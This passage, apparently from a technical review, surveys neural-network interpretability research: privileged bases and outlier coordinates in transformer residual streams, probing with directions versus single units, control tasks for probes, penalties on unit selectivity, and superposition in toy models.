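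With very small starting weights, up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one of the two tasks, and these units were mostly sensitive to the position that mattered for their task. With large starting weights, selectivity was more mixed. The networks with large weights learned up to ten times faster, because they could leave their random hidden layer almost unchanged and adjust mainly the output weights. The networks with small weights had to adapt their hidden layer to the task, but adding noise to the images hurt their performance less.

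Flesch and colleagues explain the task-specific units by how ReLU interacts with the task signal. Suppose a unit receives the blob's horizontal position, which lies between −1 and 1, plus 2 in task A or minus 2 in task B. In task A its weighted sum is between 1 and 3, so ReLU passes it on unchanged. In task B the sum is between −3 and −1, so the unit outputs 0. The unit's output therefore varies with horizontal position only in task A, where position matters. As this account predicts, most task-specific units in the trained networks had weights of opposite sign from the two task signals.

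The networks also relied on the task-specific units. When the researchers silenced them, accuracy fell to about 70%, but silencing the units that responded in both tasks did not lower it. In the networks with large starting weights, it made little difference which group the researchers silenced.

ReLU therefore makes this kind of specialisation possible, but the starting weights affect whether training produces it. So does a penalty on large weights during training, which gave similar results in networks that began with large ones. With large starting weights, the hidden layer as a whole represented both positions in both tasks, while with small ones it suppressed the irrelevant position. So the two kinds of network differed in what information they represented, not only in which axes carried it, and a population measure would also tell them apart.

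### Rotating the residual stream

In all these networks, an elementwise function acts on the layer in question or on what comes straight after it. A transformer's residual stream is different. Each block reads from the stream through one matrix, applies its activation function to the result, and adds its output back through another matrix:

x_next = x + W_out σ(W_in x).

The activation function σ acts on the block's hidden units, not on the stream's coordinates. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, also reads from and writes to the stream through matrices.

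This makes it possible to rotate the whole stream by any rotation R without changing what the network computes:

1. Replace every word's embedding e with Re.
2. Replace every reading matrix W_in with W_in Rᵀ, including the final one that produces the predictions.
3. Replace every writing matrix W_out with R W_out.

The stream now contains Rx instead of x. A block computes W_in RᵀRx = W_in x, so its activation function receives the same numbers as before. The block then adds R W_out σ(W_in x) to Rx, and the sum is R times the old result. For example, the rotation used earlier turns the stream vector (5, 0) into (3, −4) and the reading weights (1, 2) into (2.2, 0.4). The weighted sum is 5 both before and after the rotation.

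When we rotated the output of a ReLU layer, we had to add an extra step to the architecture. Here every rotated matrix is an ordinary matrix of the same kind, so the architecture stays the same.

The rotation must be the same at every layer. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that each block passes x along unchanged as well as adding to it. If a block's output used different coordinates from its input, the copied x would be in the wrong coordinates. When the blocks are nonlinear, the only possible change of coordinates is one shared by all layers, which the embedding and the final matrix absorb.

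Jeong and colleagues also measured how strongly activation functions tie layers to shared coordinates. They trained 16-layer networks on handwritten digits and compared the input directions to which neighbouring layers' weights responded most strongly. Their score is the average absolute cosine of the angle between these directions, so 1 means that they coincide. It was 0.96 with ReLU, 0.26 with no activation function and 0.44 with a nonlinear but rotation-symmetric one. With leaky ReLU it was 0.27 at a slope of 0.9 and 0.91 at a slope of 0.1, which fits the earlier point that a rotation does little harm to a layer that is almost linear. (The score shows whether layers share coordinates, not whether features lie along units.)

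### Normalisation and its gains

Most transformers also normalise the stream before each block reads it, which could in principle make some axes special. RMSNorm, one common method, computes

gᵢxᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √(Σxᵢ²/d).

Here d is the number of units and gᵢ is a learned multiplier, or gain. RMS(x) depends only on the vector's length, so dividing by it affects all directions alike. If every unit has the same gain, the whole operation also affects all directions alike.

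Separate gains stretch some axes more than others, and a rotation would change which directions they stretch. But a reading matrix always follows the gains, so we can multiply each gain into the matching column and set all the gains to 1. We can then rotate the stream as before, and the rotated network still fits the architecture and computes the same function. Separate gains may still affect how training proceeds.

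LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes the projection onto the direction that gives every unit equal weight. The permitted rotations are therefore those that keep this direction fixed, including any rotation of the other d − 1 dimensions. This direction is equally far from every unit axis, so singling it out gives no reason for a feature to align with one unit rather than another.

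In theory, then, the stream's axes should be arbitrary, and a typical feature should be spread thinly over all of them.

### Outlier coordinates and the optimiser

Trained transformers don't behave this way. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch.

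The researchers also computed kurtosis across the stream's coordinates for one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If features point in random directions, the entries of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 0 under the definition used earlier (or 3 for Elhage and colleagues, who don't subtract 3). The trained model's kurtosis was far higher. After a random rotation, it almost exactly matched that of a bell curve.

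High kurtosis shows that the native axes are unusual, but not that they mean anything, since a coordinate that was very large for every token would also raise the kurtosis.

Elhage and colleagues then tested several possible causes:

Replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that had a single gain removed the last axis-dependent step from the forward computation. The model performed as well as before, and its kurtosis remained at least as high.

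Rotating a trained model's residual stream barely changed its loss (prediction error), so the model seems to gain little from keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. Separate coordinates might have helped by reducing rounding errors, since computers store numbers with limited precision.

A model was trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every block, so that the blocks computed in one set of coordinates and the stream carried information in another. It learned as well as a model without the rotation, but the outliers now appeared in the blocks' coordinates and not in the stream's. When each read and write had its own random rotation, the model again learned just as well, but the outliers nearly disappeared from both sets of coordinates.

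Outliers therefore seem to form along the axes in which the blocks store their weights, and mostly when all the blocks share those axes. The model doesn't need outliers to perform well. By elimination, the researchers suspected Adam, the optimiser that turned the training signal into weight updates, but they said they hadn't proved it.

The training signal for each weight is its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to their gradients. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which makes the result depend on the axes. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent steps along (3, 4), whichever coordinates we use. Adam divides 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, so it steps along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes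 (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. (In both cases the step is against the gradient, to reduce the loss.)

Two other researchers later trained a 12-million-parameter language model on simple stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. The gradient descent model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so too little training can't explain why it had no outliers. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in a model of that size, but it doesn't establish how much Adam contributes to them in large models.

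Experiments by Jeong and colleagues suggest how Adam could do this. In their networks without an activation function, many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. The gradient never points along these changes, but they made up 38% to 86% of the size of Adam's updates. Adam can therefore move a network's coordinates even when doing so has no effect on the loss.

Bird's autoencoders aligned with the axes of their activation functions when trained without Adam, so alignment seems to have at least two separate causes. An elementwise function can make axes special through what it computes, and an optimiser can do so through how it changes the weights.

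### Specialised units in image transformers

Outliers may be only a statistical oddity, so Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, tested whether the units carry useful information. They used all of a layer's units to predict each voxel's response in brain scans of one person viewing natural photographs, then kept the units with the largest weights and refitted the prediction with only those. If a few specialised units account for most of the prediction, a small share of the layer's units should predict the scans better than the same share of randomly rotated units.

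This was true of several image transformers in layers whose output has no activation function. In some of them, the best native units predicted the scans as well as the same number of principal components, which are directions chosen to capture as much of the layer's variation as possible.

Training also affected how specialised the units were. Among transformers with the same architecture, those trained to match images with captions, or trained on images without labels, had more specialised units than those trained to classify labelled photographs.

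Robinson and Bonner suggest that optimisers such as Adam could be responsible, but they didn't vary the optimiser. Outliers could also account for part of the result, because a few units that vary far more than the rest would capture much of the layer's variation, as principal components do by design. Rescaling all the units to the same variance before rotating them would help show whether the result depends on more than these differences in variance. The scans come from one person, so it is unclear how general the result is.

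### Twelve language models

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* reports the most thorough test of the residual stream so far. Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues studied 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers, and the other three were versions of Mamba, which carries information through a text by a different mechanism.

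The researchers recorded each model's stream while it processed the stimuli. For sentences, they averaged over the tokens, but left out the first token and any final punctuation. These had activations orders of magnitude larger than the others in most models and had inflated the results. They then scored the match between a model and a target as follows:

1. For each unit in the target, find the single stream unit whose activations correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on a training set.
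2. Measure the correlation of each pair on held-out stimuli, keeping the sign from the training set.
3. Average over the target's units.
4. Repeat with ten random rotations of the stream, and with a rotation optimised to make the score as high as possible.

The targets were other language models, brain scans and linguistic features.

The researchers compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second copy of itself trained from different random starting weights. Across 627 sentences, the average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it was positive for all 12 pairs. The two copies of Pythia had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by a similar amount.

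The brain scans came from people reading the same sentences in two experiments. Rotation lowered the average correlation with single voxels from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and all 12 models scored lower after rotation in both. Low scores are to be expected because the scans were very noisy. Even the most reliable voxels' responses correlated at only about 0.1 between sessions.

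The linguistic features included whether a made-up word had the right ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, and how people had rated a word for qualities such as pleasantness or how strongly they experience what it names by smell. The native axes did better on average for every kind of feature, by 0.018 to 0.054. Depending on the feature, 9 to 12 of the 12 models showed the advantage.

The advantage also appeared throughout the models. At four depths for each of eight targets, the average gap was positive in all 32 cases and statistically significant in 28.

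The optimised rotation did much better than the native axes with models and linguistic features, and somewhat better with brains. A single rotation for all the linguistic features gave average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78, about as good as a separate rotation for each task. A rotation can place an axis along a decoder's weights, as in the first section. With only 23 feature values to predict and at least 768 units in each model's stream, one rotation had room for an axis for every value. The optimised score is therefore close to a population measure, and shows how well the best directions could do rather than what we should expect from trained units.

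### Readouts and changes during training

De Varda and colleagues also fitted ridge decoders for the linguistic features and measured the kurtosis of each decoder's weights. High kurtosis means that a few units receive most of the weight. In all 12 models, the weights were more concentrated on the native axes than after random rotations. They suggest that this concentration could reduce interference, since a model could change how it represents one feature without disturbing many others, but they didn't test this.

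Finally, they compared two copies of each of five sizes of Pythia at 29 points in training. The average gap between native and rotated axes grew from 0.003 before training, which they couldn't distinguish from zero, to 0.014 by the end. It grew in every size of model, and the largest increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens of text. In most of the models, the match on the native axes rose early and then fell, even while the gap continued to grow.

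The theorem by Yamins and Nayebi doesn't explain this gap, because it applies to units with an elementwise activation function. De Varda and colleagues suggest an indirect explanation. Adam separately adjusts each weight that connects a block's hidden units to the stream. If a stream coordinate receives most of its input from a few hidden units, it may take on their selectivity, and those units have an activation function that could make them similar across models. This seems plausible, but the researchers leave testing it to future work.

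### What so small a gap allows researchers to conclude

The gap is small but hard to attribute to chance. The 12 model comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve Pythia-160M, but the brain and feature tests don't have this problem. The residual stream's axes are therefore very likely not completely arbitrary in models trained in the usual way.

This doesn't mean that a unit in the stream is a good place to look for a feature. On average, a random direction matches another model's units about 92% as well as a native unit does. If a stream unit correlates with some feature, most of that correlation could come from the overall similarity of the activations, and it would appear along many other directions too. A claim about a particular unit needs its own rotation control, comparing the unit with the best of an equal number of rotated units.

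The average gap of 0.021 could also hide a lot of variation. Almost every unit might be slightly better than a random direction, or 5% of units might be better by about 0.4 and the rest no better at all. In the second case, searching through single units would be worthwhile if the researcher could tell which ones belonged to the 5%. The distribution of gaps over units would therefore be more useful here than the average.

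These results also don't carry over to the hidden units inside a transformer's blocks, which have an activation function and so a much stronger reason to have privileged axes. De Varda and colleagues note that earlier work found native axes much closer to the best rotation in convolutional networks and the sensory areas of the brain than in language models. They suggest that language may require the same units to help represent many things at once, from grammar to meaning, which would make it inefficient to give each feature its own axis.

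## Reading features from directions instead of units

When a feature doesn't lie along any one unit, researchers can look for a direction that tracks it across the whole layer. The unit axes then matter much less, but the fitting procedure matters more because it determines which direction they find.

### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest way to find a feature's direction is to subtract the mean activation vector for stimuli that lack the feature from the mean for stimuli that have it, then scale the result to length one. Another way is to fit a linear decoder for the feature and use its weights as the direction.

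The difference of means and a decoder can give different directions. Suppose a layer's first unit responds to curvature plus brightness and its second unit to brightness alone. Curved lines have a curvature of 1, straight lines have 0, and both groups are equally bright on average. The difference of means is (1, 0), so a stimulus's projection onto it is curvature plus brightness, and a bright straight line can score higher than a dim curve. A decoder can do better with the direction (0.71, −0.71), which subtracts the brightness and leaves 0.71 times the curvature.

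The difference of means shows how the feature changes the activations, while the decoder shows how to read the feature despite everything else that changes them. In the example, the decoder gives the second unit as much weight as the first, although the second unit doesn't respond to curvature, so a large weight is not evidence that a unit detects the feature.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call a direction found with a linear classifier a concept activation vector. To find one for stripes, they collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, fit a classifier to a layer's activations, and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, and 30 photographs were sometimes enough. (In convolutional layers they count each filter at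 each position as a separate coordinate, so their directions can depend on where a pattern appears in the image.)

### A tuning curve for a direction

A researcher can score graded stimuli with such a direction in three steps:

1. Fit the direction on one set of stimuli, such as photographs labelled "curved" and "straight".
2. Project the activation vector of each graded stimulus onto it, using only stimuli that played no part in the fitting.
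3. Plot the projections against the property that varies.

The shape of the tuning curve depends partly on what the researcher fitted the direction to. If the direction was fitted only to the two ends of a series, such as straight lines and tight curves, the fit doesn't determine how the projection changes in between, so it might rise steadily or jump at one point. A decoder fitted to predict the exact curvature at every step favours a steady rise, so a straight tuning curve is then less informative about the layer. To get a bell-shaped tuning curve around one orientation, the researcher would fit that orientation against all the others.

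Kim and colleagues use a similar projection to compare related concepts. They fit a direction between two sets of examples, such as dotted and striped textures, and project an image's activation vector onto it to measure which set the image is closer to. They also sort images by the cosine of the angle between the activation vector and the concept direction. When they sorted photographs of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The cosine does not depend on the length of the activation vector, so it could give a faint pattern and a strong one the same score. The plain projection is therefore better for a stimulus that varies in contrast.

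### Net2Vec: single filters against combinations

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) was an early large comparison of single units with directions. It used the Broden images from the rotation tests and covered 1,189 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of its results come from AlexNet's five convolutional layers.

They set two tasks. The segmentation task was to mark the pixels that show a concept, which was possible for the 682 concepts with pixel labels. As in Network Dissection, they matched each filter's most active regions to the labelled pixels, but they picked the best filter on training images and scored it on separate validation images. They compared that filter with a learned weighted sum of all the filters' active regions. The classification task was to tell whether an image contained the concept. For this, they averaged each filter's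 activations over the image and fitted a linear decoder.

The classification decoder is an ordinary population measure, but the segmentation score isn't, because it thresholds each filter before combining the filters. Rotating the filters would therefore change the score.

Combinations of filters did better on average than single filters in both tasks, from the first layer onwards. The gain reached a factor of four for some colours. This is striking because we might have expected a single early filter to capture a property as simple as colour.

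To find how many filters each concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi ranked the filters in the fifth layer by the size of their weights in the combination, then refitted it with only the top few. In classification, scenes came close to their best score with about 15 filters, and scores for most other types of concept levelled off by 50. In segmentation, the best scores came with 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The scores for materials and parts fell as more filters were added, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable fitting.

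These counts are rough because ranking by weight can pick the wrong filters. In the example with curvature and brightness, a researcher who chose one unit by weight could just as easily keep the brightness unit, which is useless alone. The classification task used this ranking even for the single-filter score, so that score may understate what the best filter could do.

Both single filters and combinations generally did better in deeper layers, except on colours. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single filter.

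| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The fall in the segmentation column is not good evidence that later layers have more dedicated detectors. A combination can put all its weight on one filter, so it should do worse than a single filter only when the fitting goes wrong. Fong and Vedaldi found that this happened mostly for concepts with few training images and for objects that cover less than 1% of the image. Such small objects are especially hard to locate in later layers, which have coarser resolution. Classification shows no clear trend across layers.

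They also found that many concepts share a filter. One filter in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. About 15% of first-layer filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. Some sharing is unavoidable with only 64 filters in that layer. More surprisingly, many filters in most layers were never the best choice for any concept.

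Even so, filters that segment a concept well alone also tend to have larger weights in the combination, especially in later layers. A filter's own segmentation score correlated significantly with its weight for 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, compared with 47% in the first.

The directions also depend on the task. The directions closest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse" in segmentation, but "muzzle" and "paw" in classification. A decoder that only has to tell whether a dog is present can use anything that usually accompanies dogs, including their parts. A tuning curve along the classification direction might therefore measure the visibility of a muzzle rather than the presence of a dog.

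### Sparse probing: limiting the decoder to a few units

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use sparse probing, which fits a linear decoder that may use at most k units. With k = 1 it measures the best single unit, and with k equal to the width of the layer it is an ordinary decoder. In the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, a feature needs one unit before the rotation and two afterwards. The accuracy at each k therefore shows how many axes a feature is spread over.

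Choosing the units is the hard part. A layer of 4,096 units contains about 8 million pairs and roughly 10¹⁶ sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues first keep the units with the largest difference in class means. For small k, an exact algorithm then finds the best set among these. For larger k, they fit a decoder, keep the units with the largest weights, and repeat with fewer units each time. The first step would discard the brightness unit in the earlier example, because that unit is useful only in combination with others.

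"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used sparse probing to look for more than 100 features in the hidden units inside the blocks of seven Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The results differed with depth. In early layers, the researchers looked for units that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word alone. Many single units separated the compound almost perfectly from the other phrases in the test set, but responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider sample of text. The summed activation of three such units separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. In middle layers, they found single units that seem dedicated to a broad context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go.

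Gurnee and colleagues then set some of these context units to zero. Removing the French unit from the smallest model raised its prediction error on French text by 8% and barely changed its error on other text. In the largest model, removing one such unit raised the error by only 0.2%, so a unit can be an excellent detector and still contribute little to the model's predictions.

A feature may need several units without being spread over unrelated ones. "Athlete" might need several because the model has a separate unit for each sport. Researchers can recognise this case because only one of those units responds to each athlete. A feature that the model builds from independent parts is harder to recognise. For example, "living female soccer player" could combine three units that each respond to only one property: being alive, being female or playing soccer.

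Gurnee and colleagues tested only features that are present or absent, and they aren't confident that their findings carry over to continuous ones. If ten curve units each prefer a different orientation, a probe might need all ten to predict a curve's orientation, even though each one is a clear detector. A high k can therefore reflect bell-shaped tuning instead of poor alignment with the axes.

More recent work mostly applies sparse probing to the directions that sparse autoencoders find, in order to evaluate the autoencoder. The question is still how few axes a feature needs, but the axes are now learned. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) traces this use of sparse probing back to Gurnee and colleagues. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a benchmark of 35 yes-or-no tasks that compares the results from one, two or five directions with those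 of a decoder that uses all of them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses 113 tasks and allows one or five directions.

### Decoders that learn the task themselves

A decoder might succeed because it is flexible, not because the layer represents the feature in a useful way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence. Their decoders assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, a control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A decoder can solve this task only by memorising each word's tag.

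| Decoder | Part of speech | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" defines a decoder's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising. This is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. A small network scored only 0.1 points higher than a linear decoder on the real task but was much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. The linear decoder also memorised a good deal.

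The choice of measure also reverses the order of the layers, since the first layer has the higher accuracy but the second has the larger difference. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to tell apart, which helps with both tasks.

That explanation points to a weakness in the method, because if the layer encodes word identity, a high score on the control task partly reflects the layer and not only the decoder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a probe that seemed the most selective on other evidence scored 74% on a control task, which ranked it as the least selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that control tasks are unlike language because they always give a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

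These objections are good reasons not to treat the difference as a measure of the layer alone, but a control can still rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserts them into another run. It uses probes to predict which states will still lead to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

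A similar control would work for graded stimuli. Suppose a decoder predicts curvature over ten steps, with many drawings at each step. The researcher can randomly reassign the ten curvature values to the steps and refit the decoder. If it predicts the scrambled values just as well, the layer distinguishes the steps but doesn't arrange them in order of curvature, and the smooth tuning curve came from the fitting.

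Controls of this kind don't detect when a decoder is reading a correlated feature. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for politicians trained on politicians' names and random words might only detect that something is a person. The remedy is to include people who aren't politicians and political terms that aren't people.

### Features that the network doesn't use

To test whether a readable feature affects the output, Kim and colleagues measure how the score for a class changes when the activations move slightly along a concept direction v:

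S = ∇h · v,

where ∇h lists how fast the class score h changes with each coordinate of the layer. If ∇h is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. They then report the share of a class's images for which S is positive. Like a decoder's output, S is the same in any rotated coordinates.

They tested the method on networks whose training photographs had captions naming the object. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others, so a network could learn to rely on the caption, the picture or both. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much each network used the picture. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture however reliable the captions were. For cucumbers, they relied on the picture more when the captions were less reliable. The concept scores closely followed both patterns.

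The score counts only the sign of S, so a tiny effect that appears in every image gets the maximum score of 1. It also tests only small steps. Setting a unit to zero, as Gurnee and colleagues did, is a larger intervention and measures the size of the effect on prediction error.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Biases* that researchers usually intervene on directions they have already found with a decoder or a similar tool, so they don't test whatever the tool missed. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour.

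### Making the comparison with units fair

In a layer with 4,096 units, a researcher can search only that many single units but infinitely many directions. With only 100 training stimuli, some direction will almost certainly separate any two groups of them perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random.

Researchers can detect this kind of overfitting with held-out stimuli, provided they don't use those stimuli to make any choices. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this rule for probes limited to 1, 20 or 100 autoencoder features. It repeats the feature selection within each training portion when tuning the probes by cross-validation, and keeps a separate set for the final test. Kim and colleagues also check the direction itself, because even a random set of photographs produces some concept vector. They refit this vector many times, typically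 500, against different random images, and reject the concept if its scores don't consistently differ from 0.5. In one layer, this check removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

Testing on held-out stimuli doesn't make the two searches equal. With enough data, the decoder should do at least as well as the best single unit whether or not the axes are special, so its advantage alone is weak evidence about alignment.

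A researcher can plot a sparse probe's accuracy against k on the native axes and compare it with a baseline from several random rotations. A ridge decoder that uses all the units is equally accurate on native and rotated axes. If the sparse probe's accuracy rises faster at small k on the native axes, a few units carry more of the feature than a few random directions do. The earlier finding that language models concentrate their readout weights on fewer native units than rotated ones uses the same comparison.

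### Strong signals and weak ones

Population measures can also favour some features over others. Lampinen and colleagues review experiments on small ReLU networks that received 32 binary inputs and learned two tasks. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard task was to report whether an odd number of four other inputs were active. The networks learned both perfectly, so a linear decoder could read both answers from the last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%.

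One reason is that the networks learned the easy feature first. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap. The other is that networks can compute the hard feature in several ways, so its signal spreads over more dimensions.

The imbalance affects distance-based comparisons most. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look very similar to each other.

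Decoders are less vulnerable to differences in signal strength, which have no effect if the activations are noiseless and large weights aren't penalized. A ridge penalty, however, shrinks the decoder's predictions more when the signal is weaker. Suppose the easy feature's signal has a variance of 50 and the hard one's has 5, and the penalty is equivalent to adding 5 to each. The predictions then shrink to 50/55 = 91% of the true range for the easy feature and 5/10 = 50% for the hard one, so the hard feature's tuning curve looks much flatter. The predictions would still correlate perfectly with the true values in this simple case, but with noise or few stimuli the correlation would fall, and it would fall further for the weaker signal.

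This isn't a reason to go back to single units. Most units in these networks responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one tended to vary more with the easy one. A researcher who labelled each unit by its strongest response would miss the hard feature almost entirely. A decoder fitted to the hard feature would find it, but the researcher has to think of the feature first.

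For graded stimuli, it helps to report the decoder's accuracy separately from the size of the signal. If a complex feature becomes easier to decode in later layers under a fixed ridge penalty, this may only be because its signal is larger there.

### Training networks against selective units

If directions can carry a feature without selective units, a network should be able to do without selective units altogether. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding the class selectivity index to the training objective:

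loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity index).

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. With α = −1, the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, rose from 51.6% to 53.6%, while its mean index fell from 0.35 to 0.22. With α = −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, a penalty could cut the index by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward lowered accuracy, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

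The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units instead of removing it. In one of two checks for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks trained with and without the penalty using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotation and stretching. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from those trained without it than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the layers.

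Second, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer that gave the highest mean selectivity index, fitting it on validation images and scoring it on test images. The rotated axes were always more selective than the units, as expected, since the rotation was optimised for selectivity. But their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, and Leavitt and Morcos conclude that the penalty suppresses selectivity along all axes, not only the units' axes.

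That conclusion holds for the network as a whole but less well for its last layers. In the final two convolutional layers, the best rotated axes were about as selective with a strong penalty as without one. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that these layers' closeness to the output limits the penalty's effect. Much of the selectivity there may have moved from single units to other directions, in which case a researcher who scored only units would find a loss of selectivity that a search over directions would not show.

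Classes can still be readable when the index is low along every axis. The network's output layer is itself a linear decoder of the last hidden layer, and in ResNet18 it worked better with a moderate penalty than without one. The index is high for axes that respond to one class and respond little to the others, but a decoder can combine many axes that each respond to several classes.

The experiment also concerns selectivity for classes, not for simpler features. A curve detector responds to curves in teapots, dogs and cars, so its class selectivity index is already low. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty while keeping all its curve detectors.

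## Superposition: more features than units

If a layer represents its features along perpendicular directions, some rotation gives every feature its own unit. No rotation can do this when the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea to studies of word embeddings. The clearest demonstrations come from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, who generated artificial data so they knew every feature in advance.

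### A network that has to compress

Each input to the toy model is a list x of d feature values, and the network has to reproduce the list after passing it through a hidden layer with only m units:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i, so the hidden vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read feature i, the network projects h onto wᵢ, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. The hidden layer has no activation function of its own, so we can rotate it without changing the output. Superposition therefore doesn't require a privileged basis.

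Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to represent five features of different importance. They varied the features' sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is absent. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

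*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that shows why sparsity matters. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share one hidden unit, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The network recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This works unless both features are present, when they cancel and both outputs are 0. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always reporting 0 for the second gives an error of p. With p = 0.1, sharing the unit reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

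In the same example, the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the share is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% when p = 0.01. A poor score from a linear decoder therefore doesn't prove that a layer lacks a feature.

### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives it a privileged basis. Some units then represented a single feature, while others became polysemantic. Superposition can therefore produce polysemantic units even when a privileged basis favors aligning features with units.

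The hidden ReLU also prevents the layer from storing two features with opposite signs, because it sets negative activations to zero. Features can still share units by activating overlapping groups of them. Suppose a layer has four units and each feature activates two. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can hold six features. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, the average activation of its two units is 1. The average for any other feature's pair is 0.5 or 0, so a threshold above 0.5 removes the other features. Every unit responds to three features, but each feature can still be identified when it appears alone.

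Training sometimes finds codes like this. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When trained to minimize squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it used 5 to 7 units for each feature, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. The training objective, as well as the number of features, can therefore affect whether units become polysemantic.

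### Why no rotation can separate the features

If every feature had its own axis, the feature directions would all be perpendicular and every overlap wᵢ·wⱼ would be zero. A space with m dimensions has at most m perpendicular directions. With more than m features, some overlaps must be nonzero, and rotation doesn't change them.

The overlaps can be small, though. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring sign, is at least

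√[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))].

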